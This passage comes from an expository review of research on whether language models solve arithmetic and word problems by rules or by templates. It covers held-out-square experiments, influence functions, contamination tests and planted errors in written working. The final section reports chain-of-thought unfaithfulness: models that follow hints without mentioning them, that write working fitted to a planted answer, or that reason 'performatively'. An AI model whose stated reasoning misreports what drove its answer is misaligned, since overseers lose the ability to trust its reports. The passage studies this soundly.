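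The experiment tests arithmetic more than the choice of relation. Within each task, every problem had the same wording and needed the same relation, and GPT-2 had to answer without writing out any steps. A model could fail this test and still set up the card problem correctly, dividing the fee by the difference in rates instead of by Card B's full 3%.

### Sums with written steps

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out each sum digit by digit before answering. These steps made it much more accurate when the withheld square had sides of 20 or more, but less accurate when the sides were 10. The remaining errors formed triangles.

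The model correctly answered 85 for 42 + 43, which lies outside the triangles. The units give 2 + 3 = 5 and the tens give 4 + 4 = 8. The model failed on 47 + 48, which lies inside one of the triangles. The units give 7 + 8 = 15, so the model has to write 5 and carry 1, and the tens then give 4 + 4 + 1 = 9.

The removed square contained all sums of two numbers in the forties, so the training data never included 4 + 4 in the tens column. It did include 4 + 4 in the units column, in sums such as 14 + 24, and the model evidently reused that step. But the units column never receives a carry, so 4 + 4 + 1 was missing from the training data entirely. Another triangle contained sums such as 57 + 58, which need 5 + 5 in the tens column and a carry into the hundreds.

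Hu and colleagues conclude that the model was still reproducing steps from its training data. That is true, but there are only 200 such steps, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, and an ordinary training set contains them all. Removing the square happened to take a few of them out. By the team's own unit-rules criterion, a model that has learned all 200 steps counts as reasoning by rules. A pupil who knew that 4 + 4 = 8 could work out 4 + 4 + 1 without having seen it. The model's failure to do so is a weakness, but a much smaller one than needing a nearby example for every sum.

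### The same test on larger models

GPT-2 is very small by present standards. Hu and colleagues repeated the base-9 task with Meta's Llama-2-7B, which is about 56 times as large. They trained it from scratch on this task alone. It solved 92% of problems with a random split and 30.2% of those in a removed square. A larger range of numbers raised its accuracy on a random split to 100%, but it still failed on much of the square.

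In base 9, 400 + 401 is 801, but the model answered 501, getting only the first digit wrong. It made the same error on the next two sums, answering 502 and 503. The removed square contained all sums of two numbers that begin with 4, so the model had never added 4 and 4 in the hundreds column. Hu and colleagues take these errors as a sign that the model relied on closely related cases. But an answer blended from neighbouring sums should have been close to 800, so separate partial rules for each digit would explain 501 better.

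The team also fine-tuned the ordinary Llama-2-7B, already pre-trained on general text, on base-9 sums. This time no clear hole appeared, and the errors ran along diagonals both inside and outside the square. When the team replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA, the hole came back. The earlier training had helped with digits but not with unfamiliar symbols, though someone who understood the rule could have applied it to the letters with little trouble.

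OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did better still when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on base-9 sums. They withheld 18.5% of the sums, in a square so large that its centre was about 150 steps from the nearest training example. The model got 97.5% of the withheld sums right, compared with 99.98% when the withheld sums were chosen at random. Prior knowledge of base 9 probably doesn't explain this, because a version of GPT-3.5 solved only about 9% of three-digit base-9 sums without fine-tuning or examples.

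The remaining errors clustered inside the square, which Hu and colleagues also take as evidence of case-based reasoning. They suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. But if an example 150 steps away counts as a neighbour, it is hard to think of a result that would show a model had learned the rule.

GPT-3.5 depended on similar examples when it had to learn base-9 addition from its prompt. For each test problem, researchers gave it ten worked examples, five random and five that differed from the test problem in a single digit, then deleted examples in various combinations. In all 14 problems tested, deleting the similar examples reduced accuracy more than deleting the random ones. The researchers had chosen these problems because the examples helped so much with them, so the result may not hold where a model already knows the task.

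### Teaching the rule explicitly

Written steps don't show why each step follows. Hu and colleagues therefore tried rule-following fine-tuning, which puts the rule itself in the prompt as a short program for column addition. The model learns to quote the line of the program it is carrying out, state the current values, and give the result of the step, until it has dealt with every digit.

The training sums had one to five digits, and the test sums were longer. Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right after this training, compared with less than 40% after training on ordinary written steps. GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of 12-digit sums right after training on only 100 examples. If its errors were spread evenly over the 12 digits, it got fewer than one digit in 230 wrong.

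The errors also looked like the slips a person makes when copying long numbers. The models always chose the right line of the program but sometimes carried it out wrongly. For example, when asked to remove the last digit from the list 9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7, a model might remove the last two.

The team removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. Accuracy fell most when the model no longer quoted the program line by line. It changed little when the team left the program out of the prompt but the model still quoted it in the answer. Once the model has written "total = digit1 + digit2 + carry", it only has to find three nearby numbers and add them, and the same line works for a sum of any length.

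A language model can apply a rule to problems much longer than those it was trained on, at least when it spells the rule out, but that doesn't mean models usually do so. The method needs a carefully written program for each task, and the team expects models to learn to follow such programs from earlier training on other material. A model answering the two-card problem gets no program, so it first has to find the relation between the fee and the rates.

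### Problems longer than any in training

Other experiments withhold every problem above a certain size, rather than a group from the middle of the range. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on three tasks: multiplication, a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in which house, and a problem that involves choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total without choosing any two that are next to each other in the list.

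Researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with their answers. It was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it on written steps didn't fix this. The researchers also trained for far longer than seemed useful, because small networks sometimes learn a general method long after they have memorised their examples. One such run, which cost $50,000, did not improve accuracy on the larger problems.

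A model that got 99% of steps right would still solve 55% of problems with 60 steps, so occasional errors can't explain both near-perfect results on problems of familiar sizes and complete failure on larger ones.

To test their view that models match familiar pieces of a calculation, Dziri and colleagues counted how often such pieces occurred in the training data. For 7 × 49, the pieces are 7 × 9 = 63, 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34, which lead to 343. Pieces of problems that GPT-3 got right were much more common in the data than pieces of problems it got wrong. This is only a correlation, because common pieces may also be easy ones, and the team could not look inside GPT-3 to see what it used.

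The models had also learned some narrower rules. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 7 × 49 ends in 3, as 7 × 9 does. Models often got this digit right in answers that were otherwise wrong, as the bundle-of-heuristics account predicts.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found almost the opposite with word problems. They trained a GPT-2-sized network from scratch on program-generated problems. In a typical problem, each dance studio has 17 daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High equals the sum of those two numbers. Several more statements like these follow, in random order, and the question is how many backpacks Central High has. All calculations are modulo 23, so 17 + 13 is 7, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

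A model could not pass this test by recalling whole solutions. Even ignoring names and numbers, the harder set of problems has at least 90 trillion different solution patterns, and the team made sure that none of the patterns in the test problems had appeared in training. The model solved 99% of new problems that were the same length as its training problems. It also solved roughly 80% of problems that needed 32 operations, although its training solutions had at most 21. The grading covered every line of the solution as well as the answer. The problems contained many quantities that weren't needed for the answer, and the model almost never calculated them.

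Template matching for whole problems can't explain these results. Matching individual steps can explain part of them, because every step adds, subtracts or multiplies two numbers below 23, and the model could easily have seen all such steps in training. But the model also had to work out which quantities the answer depended on, and in what order to calculate them, in arrangements it had never seen. Ye and colleagues have good evidence that it used a general procedure for that part of the task.

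Several differences could explain why their model handled longer problems and GPT-3 did not. Their model was trained on an enormous variety of arrangements, and its arithmetic never got harder as the problems grew, whereas longer multiplications have more digits and carries. They also replaced GPT-2's original method of representing each token's position. Research that Hu and colleagues cite found that the choice of method strongly affects whether small networks can handle longer inputs, so a model may fail on long sums because it has never trained on positions that far along.

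The synthetic problems leave out much of what makes the two-card problem difficult. Every relation appears in a plain sentence from a fixed set, and the solver never has to work out that "no annual fee" means zero or that the alternative to Card B is Card A.

### New combinations of familiar steps

A model may know two steps and still be unable to combine them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The researchers trained small networks from scratch to perform two operations in a row, writing the intermediate string before the answer, and withheld some combinations from training.

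| Training combinations | Test combination | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace twice; replace then move; move then replace | Move twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace then move | Move then replace | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the model carried out the first step correctly but gave the wrong answer. If it fell back on the nearest combination it knew, it would replace the letters in the second step and answer CCYRN instead of PLEAP. In the second row, the model took the wrong step but gave the correct answer. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the model could use the combination it had practised and still get the right string.

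When Zhao and colleagues trained models on four-letter strings and tested them on strings of three or five letters, the models often added or dropped letters to get back to four, an error characteristic of template matching. The researchers describe the reasoning that models write as a "brittle mirage" when problems differ from the training data. They found similar trends after fine-tuning two larger models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data.

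With only three training combinations, though, a network can avoid mistakes in training without learning that the two steps are separate, by treating each combination as a single procedure. Ye and colleagues' model could not have done this because it had to handle billions of arrangements. When Zhao and colleagues added the missing combination to the fine-tuning data, at a rate of only about 15 examples in 100,000, the models quickly learned it.

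The paper also offers a mathematical argument, but it doesn't settle much. Leaving out a small term for sampling error, its theorem states that

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ

where B is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 to 1. This sets a ceiling on the error and doesn't require the error to rise. If none of the test problems could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the ceiling is at least 2B, twice the largest error that is possible. The theorem therefore allows a model to do perfectly or terribly on entirely new problems.

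### Whether reinforcement learning combines skills

Current reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which might teach them to combine steps because it lets them try solutions no one has shown them. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 training problems in each experiment.

Reinforcement learning often helped when the test problems were harder versions of the training problems. On logic puzzles, the model started at 30% accuracy and gained 61 percentage points at the difficulty it had practised and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The gains disappeared at higher levels. On the hardest problems about common factors, accuracy stayed at 3% even when training included every easier level.

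Combining two skills went much worse. In one example, the training problems ask for the highest common factor of two whole numbers or the real roots of a polynomial, and the test problem asks for the highest common factor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. Training made the model much better at each separate skill, but in almost every case it did not make the model reliably better at problems that needed both.

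This example also shows why such failures are hard to interpret. The factor x² + 1 has no real roots, so someone who could only find real roots and common factors of whole numbers would still need to learn something new. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose combinations of skills that require more than applying one after the other. Their results are evidence against flexible problem-solving, but less clear evidence against the ability to carry out known steps in a new order.

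*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues studied that simpler ability and got a more positive result. Their models first learned individual functions, such as f and g, without seeing the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn this combination and use what they had learned in new settings.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that its authors consider in tension with this one. Its problems chain together several small calculations, each of which may need the result of the one before. One model was fine-tuned on data that included chains of two calculations, and another on separate calculations only. Both were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five. The first model improved on the longer chains, but the second didn't improve at all, although it could do each calculation separately. Both studies could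 be right if Yuan and colleagues' models had already learned something about chaining steps, for example from ordinary text.

Even models that learn to combine steps may handle some arrangements better than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with new structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (6 − 2) earlier than deeply nested ones, and still had trouble with nesting on the right, as in 3 × (5 + (6 − 2)). Both kinds are easy to evaluate by applying the rules of arithmetic, but a model that writes from left to right has to write "3 ×" before it has worked out the rest, which may explain the difficulty.

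*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled every stage of training and found that reinforcement learning can reliably carry a skill over to a new setting only if the model has already had some exposure to that setting, though a small amount can be enough. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, adding an intermediate stage of training before reinforcement learning gave results 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone, with the same amount of computation. If large models behave the same way, a model might need to see only a few texts about credit cards before it could apply what it had learned from other word problems to problems about credit cards.

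### Choosing what to withhold

All these experiments depend on a decision about which examples count as similar. Hu and colleagues assumed that sums with nearby numbers do. When the pre-trained Llama-2-7B showed no drop in accuracy inside the withheld square, they suggested that it might have been relying on other cases outside the square. That is possible, but the test is weak if researchers can change their definition of similarity after seeing the result. Before they train the model, they need to specify what counts as similar and how large a drop in accuracy would support each account.

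Choosing which examples to withhold is harder for word problems than for sums. A problem about a $95 fee and a 2-point rate gap is close to the two-card problem in its numbers and wording. The warehouse-club problem is worded differently but needs the same division, as might a phone-plan problem. If the researchers removed only the credit-card problems, a model could still rely on the others. If they removed every problem about recovering a fixed cost, the model might fail because it had no chance to learn the rule.

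A collapse in accuracy also doesn't prove that a model trained on all the examples was relying on the nearby ones, because the two models may have learned different methods. For example, a network that adds clock hours by combining angles was trained on a random 80% of the sums and got all the rest right. When Hu and colleagues instead removed a square containing about 8% of the addition table, all five networks they trained got sums in that square wrong. The missing examples were clearly needed for learning, but a network that has learned to combine angles may no longer depend on them when it answers.

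Small or narrowly trained models may also differ from the large ones that people use, and either kind can do better. GPT-3.5 coped with a far larger hole in its training data than GPT-2 did, while Ye and colleagues' small network solved synthetic problems that GPT-4 could not solve from a few examples. Training a leading model from scratch without any break-even problems would provide stronger evidence, but it would cost vastly more than the $50,000 that Dziri and colleagues spent on one fine-tuning run. Researchers can instead search an existing model's training data for similar problems, or use influence functions to estimate how much particular documents changed the probability of an answer.

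## Whether the solution was already in the training data

If a page in the training data works through the two-card problem and arrives at $4,800, a model could answer correctly by recalling that page. But finding the page wouldn't prove that the model relied on it, and a model could also learn to get $4,800 from pages that never mention the number. Researchers who study trained models have therefore tried to estimate which training documents made an answer more probable, and have also tested models on problems whose solutions no training document can contain.

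### How influence functions work

The direct way to find out what a document contributed is to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models' answers. That is far too expensive for a large language model, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function. It gives the change in an answer's probability if a document x had counted slightly more in training:

influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

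L(x) is the model's loss on the document, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability, and f is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the answer.

1. Work out how a small change in each of the network's settings would change the loss on the document. The resulting list of numbers is ∇L(x), and training on the document moves the settings in the opposite direction.
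2. Allow for the rest of the training data. Some settings can move freely, while others affect the predictions for many documents. H, a table called the Hessian, records how sharply the total loss curves as the settings change. Multiplying by its inverse estimates where the settings would end up if the document counted slightly more.
3. Work out how a small change in each setting would change f, multiply this list by the one from step 2, entry by entry, and add up the results.

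A positive total means that the document made the answer more probable.

We can test the estimate on the small model from the kernel-machine argument, which multiplied the rate gap by its one setting, w, to find how much more Card B returns than Card A on $4,800 of spending. Suppose its training data contain two correct cases (a gap of 1 point gives $48, and 3 points give $144) and one misprint, in which 2 points give $100 instead of $96. Minimising the squared errors gives w = 48.57, so the model answers $97.14 for a gap of 2 points. The influence function predicts that removing the misprint would lower this to $96.33, but retraining without it gives $96. The influence function underestimates the drop because H is calculated from all three cases, including the misprint.

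With millions of documents, removing one barely changes H, but H is too large to calculate. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, one for each pair of parameters. Researchers therefore use an approximation that treats the network's layers as independent and covers only some of the parameters.

### Tracing answers about mountains and slopes

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, both trained on the same data. The team sampled 5 million passages from that data, about 2.5 billion tokens, and estimated how much each passage influenced the models' answers.

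Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 mathematical ones. Half of the mathematical questions asked for the slope of the line through two points. For the points (93, 28) and (74, 47), the slope is

(47 − 28) / (74 − 93) = −1

The smaller model also did two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. These tasks are close to the two-card problem, because the break-even formula divides one difference by another and 0.01S = 0.03S − 96 is also a linear equation. The team chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time.

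For each question, Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even counting cases where the steps appeared in separate documents.

The answers to many of the steps were in the sample, but usually not near the top of the ranking. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the team found documents that contained the answer to a step but ranked below the top 500.

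The difference between facts and mathematics is smaller for single steps than for whole answers. Of the 43 documents found to contain a step that the smaller model needed, nine were among the most influential 0.02%. For facts, the figure was 35 of 73. For the larger model, it was four of seven for steps and 15 of 17 for facts. A document chosen at random has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of ranking so high, so documents with the right step were heavily over-represented. They may rank high because they contain the right kind of worked arithmetic, regardless of the specific numbers. The search may also have been more thorough near the top of the ranking.

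These explanations are hard to separate. For example, a page of exercises on the order of operations contains 5 − 3 inside a longer expression, and it ranked second in influence for the question (5 − 3) × 12. But it was also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 two-step sums, so its influence probably doesn't come from that one subtraction. By comparison, a page of trivia that gave the height of Mount Everest was in the top ten for only 4 of 40 factual questions.

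Across the whole sample, when two questions needed the same procedure with different numbers, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence the other similarly. This was true in three of the four combinations of model and task, and the correlation was strongest for the larger model's slope questions. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, nor did most pairs of mathematical questions that needed different procedures.

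With 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.0025 would be statistically significant, so the significance of these correlations means little. Ruis and colleagues got better evidence from control questions such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?", which look like the slope questions but need no calculation. On these questions the correlation mostly disappeared, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the original correlations. The team thinks that some of the original correlation comes from the way the solutions were formatted.

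Many of the influential documents explained the procedure. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation. For the smaller model, this was true for 16 of the questions. One of these documents was a short JavaScript program containing the line "m = (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)".

Code was more common among the influential documents than in the training data overall. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, appeared about ten times as often as expected by chance, and other code about twice as often. But code was just as over-represented among documents that made the correct working less probable, and it was also over-represented for the control questions. The ranking therefore shows that code strongly affects these answers,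 but not that it helps on balance or matters especially for reasoning.

### What this means for the card problem

A model could learn to solve the two-card problem from documents that don't mention credit cards. A business textbook might divide a bakery's $12,000 of fixed costs by its $3 profit per cake to find that it breaks even at 4,000 cakes. Doctor of Credit's post does the same kind of division for a warehouse club. Both documents could make $4,800 a more probable answer to the two-card problem, although neither contains that number. A page that divides a card's fee by its full cash-back rate could make $4,800 less probable by making $3,200 more probable, even though the page's own calculation is correct.

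Both template matching and rule application can explain such a result. The JavaScript line is a template with four blanks for the coordinates, and a model that had stored it would only need to fill them in. But the line also states the general relation between two points and a slope, so a model that had learned this relation would be applying a rule. Either way, the same documents would influence every slope question, whatever its numbers. Ruis and colleagues describe the models' strategy as combining procedural knowledge from many documents and contrast it with retrieving answers, which leaves open whether the models retrieve procedures.

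The slope questions contained no trap like the $3,000 cap on Card B's higher rate, so they couldn't separate the two accounts.

The results count more heavily against answer interpolation, which predicts that documents with similar numbers would be the most influential. Ruis and colleagues used another language model, Command R+, to label how each of the top 500 documents was related to the question. For the two-step sums, the label "similar arithmetic operations on other numbers" appeared 4,691 times, compared with 2,246 times for the same operations on similar numbers. For the smaller model's slope questions, though, "similar numbers" appeared 7,312 times and "other numbers" never appeared. The labels are rough, since one appears 10,787 times for only 10,000 pairs of a slope question and a document. They don't rule out some blending of nearby cases, particularly for slopes.

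### How far to trust the rankings

An influence score is an estimate, and the best way to check it is to retrain without the high-scoring documents. Ruis and colleagues did this on a small scale by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, some of which involved adding, subtracting or counting. The model got 57% of the test questions right when they removed 2,000 examples at random, but 38% when they removed the 2,000 with the highest influence scores. The scores therefore identify examples that matter for accuracy, at least in fine-tuning. The same check wasn't feasible for the original training data.

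More recent work gives reason for caution about longer training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 86 million and 152 million parameters on equal parts web text and arithmetic. They predicted each document's effect by following it through every training step, then compared the predictions with the results of retraining. For the larger network, predictions over windows of 100 steps closely matched those results, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Over the smaller network's whole training run, the numbers in the calculation grew too large for the computer to represent. After the team limited their growth, the correlation was about 0.2, which is close to chance.

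The rankings also depended on the particular training run. When Lee and colleagues trained on the same documents with a different random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (−0.01 to 0.09). But the kinds of documents with the strongest effects stayed the same. If Command R behaves similarly, the finding that procedural documents influence mathematical answers is more reliable than the list of specific documents that did so. The comparison is indirect, because the two teams used different methods and the later study used much smaller networks.

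Lee and colleagues also found that worked examples mattered more than code. In one experiment with continued training, the network solved 148 of 200 new problems after they deleted random documents from the training data, 139 after they deleted code, and none after they deleted worked examples. The worked examples had the same layout as the test problems, so the network may have needed them partly to learn the format.

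The influence scores for Command R also cover the whole written solution, including any mistakes. In the slope example above, the smaller model correctly reached 19/−19, then wrote that it had to multiply by −1 to reverse the line's direction. Multiplying would have given +1, but the model still wrote the correct answer, −1. A document can score highly because it makes this kind of text more probable, even if it doesn't help the model calculate.

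Sampling is another weakness. If the full training data contained 2.5 trillion tokens, the sample would include about one passage in a thousand, and a solution that appeared on 100 pages would have a 90% chance of being absent from it. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed rare documents the models relied on. They think this is unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant and a model shouldn't need rare documents to subtract small numbers. That argument is convincing for (7 − 4) × 7 but weaker for the two-card problem, which may have appeared on only a few pages of the training data.

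The study also left out fine-tuning. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to that stage. The examples that most improved mathematical performance came mainly from mathematics, but code also contributed noticeably. This supports the idea that code can help, but the researchers considered only examples with a positive influence, so their results don't show how much other code did harm.

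### Problems written after training

Most leading developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't trace a model's answers back to it. They can still test whether the data included test questions or their solutions, a problem called contamination, by writing new problems and comparing the model's scores on them with its scores on public ones.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a collection of 1,205 problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from a language model. Unlike the GSM-Symbolic variants, these problems were entirely new. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make a $24 profit, so he has to sell them at $44 each.

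Testing whether a model has memorized GSM8K solutions requires new problems that are as hard as the originals. "A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" matched its new problems to GSM8K by number of steps and size of answers, then checked the match with people who hadn't written any of the problems. Given four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones.

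Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Nearly all sizes of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models showed a drop. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Small differences don't mean much, because chance alone could produce a gap of two or three points between tests of this size.

Even the models that scored much lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K could solve many problems they had never seen. Phi-2 did 6% worse on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it. Recalling solutions from the training data can't explain those correct answers, although it may have raised Phi-2's GSM8K score.

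To test whether contamination caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. A model usually assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned the questions higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The paper's abstract labels this figure r², which would imply a stronger relationship.) One model with a large drop, trained partly on machine-generated solutions, assigned the test questions relatively low probability. The Llemma models, whose training data are public and include a few GSM8K examples, had almost no drop.

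A model can therefore become too specialised in a test without having seen its questions. Its developers may have trained it on very similar problems, or kept whichever version scored best, so a low score on new problems could reflect reliance on familiar templates as well as memorised answers. A high score could also come from template matching, because the new problems were designed to resemble the old ones. The team promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have seen its problems.

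Current models have also solved problems that no one had solved before. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of 68 open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, each requiring a computer-checkable proof or disproof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two with one attempt and a $300 budget for each problem, and four other models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved five in total. No solutions were known in August 2026, and the models' training data ended earlier, so they couldn't have recalled a finished solution. But Astra may have combined known methods in a new way. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas and techniques, and that even experts need time to tell which ideas are new. The models could also consult 476,000 mathematics papers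 while they worked. Astra's results also don't show how it would solve the two-card problem, since a model that can find a new proof might still use a familiar template for a familiar question.

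## Whether the written working is the rule being applied

Models now usually show their working. A model asked about the two cards might write that Card B costs $96 more and returns 2% more, so the holder has to spend 96 / 0.02 = $4,800 to break even. The model may not have reached its answer through these steps, even though they look like a rule being applied.

The written steps may produce the answer, as they do for a pupil who writes down 96 and 0.02 and then divides. The model may instead have recalled $4,800 and then generated steps that lead to it. It may also have recalled the steps themselves as a template, in which case it would write the same lines even if a cap on the 3% rate meant that Card B never broke even.

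### Planting an error in the working

If a model is given a solution to the two-card problem that begins with the false statement that the rates differ by 4 percentage points, it can finish the solution in two ways. A model that uses the statement will get 96 / 0.04 = $2,400, while one that gets its answer from somewhere else will still write $4,800.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ran this kind of test on 13 models with 100 GSM8K problems. Each model received a question and the first few steps of a solution, which it had to complete. The steps were either all correct or included one equation with a false result. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for eight of the models.

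| Model | Correct steps | One false result | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 | −58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 | −56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 | −35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 | −25 |
| Mistral Large | 97 | 89 | −8 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 | 92 | −7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 95 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 | +1 |
| Average of all 13 | 96.4 | 78.4 | −18 |

Small models lost far more than the average, and large models far less. The five models that the paper lists at roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer lost 41 points on average, and the other eight lost about 4. The paper doesn't mark GPT 5.2's loss as statistically significant, but it doesn't mark Llama's 35-point loss either, and chance is very unlikely to produce a loss that large in 100 problems.

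In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more, and then gives half of them away. The altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27, although the correct answer is 28. The written error clearly influenced its answer, but the model carried out the next step correctly. A big drop in accuracy on this test is therefore a sign that a model's answer depends on the written solution, as it would if the steps produced the answer, and not that the model lacks rules.

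Small models could mostly use the correct value when it was in the text, even when a false one followed it. Another condition kept the correct equation and added a remark after it that the problem's author thought the result was something else. Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3B each lost only 7 points.

Resistance to a planted error is harder to interpret because a model can reach the correct answer in several ways. It may check each step against the rules of arithmetic and reject the false one. It may ignore the supplied steps and solve the problem from the beginning by its usual method. It may also recall the answer, because GSM8K has been public since 2021.

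The written responses give a little evidence of how the models got past errors in the supplied steps. One altered solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and recalculated 33, so it had evidently compared the two values. But it also went through the amounts again when the supplied steps were correct, and a model that does this would often get past an error without looking for one. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution for mistakes, then wrote 40 − 7 = 33 without naming the error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score alone doesn't show whether it noticed the errors or just recalculated the steps.

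It would help to know how well the same model does with no working at all. If it can't solve a problem without writing steps, its recovery from a planted error must depend on the steps it writes afterwards. Aravindan and Kejriwal came closest to testing this when they deleted the later steps and ended the text with "Therefore, the answer is:". Most models were no less accurate, but they were free to write out the missing steps, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in one of the printed examples.

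The errors in *Fragile Thoughts* also appear in a solution supplied by someone else, which a model may treat as a draft to correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) instead puts the flawed step at the start of the model's own response. Some of its errors are wrong calculations and others are wrong choices, such as a misapplied theorem. The wrong choices matter more for word problems, because a model that always catches errors like 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.04 could still miss that a solution had compared Card B with cash.

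A planted final answer may affect a model differently from a planted step, so *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), which tests models as graders of mathematical solutions, corrupts the steps and the final answer separately. It cites work by Garcia showing that models reading a chain of thought tend to follow its stated answer, and that small models do so most. A false equation near the end of a short solution can look like a final answer, so some of the small models' losses may come from copying it.

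One of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes in *Fragile Thoughts* looks more like working written to fit an answer. The problem is to find how many minutes David needs to wash 64 windows, and the altered solution gives the total as 9,600 seconds. The model worked out the correct answer, 160 minutes, then multiplied it by 60 and answered 9,600. Every calculation is right, but the multiplication by 60 makes sense only as a way to reach the number in the altered solution.

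### Whether the working reports what determined the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes what determined the answer. To test this, they often slip a hint into a question and check whether the model follows it without mentioning it. These tests show that written reasoning can leave out an important influence, but they provide little evidence about how a model solves a word problem without a hint.

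Cases in which a model writes wrong steps but gives the right answer are more directly relevant to mathematics. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites several and suggests that the models may have used calculations they didn't write down. The Command R model that wrote an unnecessary multiplication by −1 but still gave the correct slope may be another example. A model could also produce this pattern by miscopying a figure and then going back to the numbers in the question.

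A wrong line of working may not reflect everything the network computed. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes, which are simple programs that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. On three-digit additions, the probes could recover the correct sum even when the model wrote a wrong one. Probes trained on these additions also worked well on the written solutions to GSM8K problems that need only addition. This doesn't prove that the network worked out the right sum and then discarded it, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

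*Lie to Me* (2026) concludes that the faithfulness of written reasoning depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. It draws on experiments that cut a model's reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Emmons and colleagues and Sydney Von Arx found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs that reasoning to perform well. Boppana and colleagues found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and call this "performative" reasoning.

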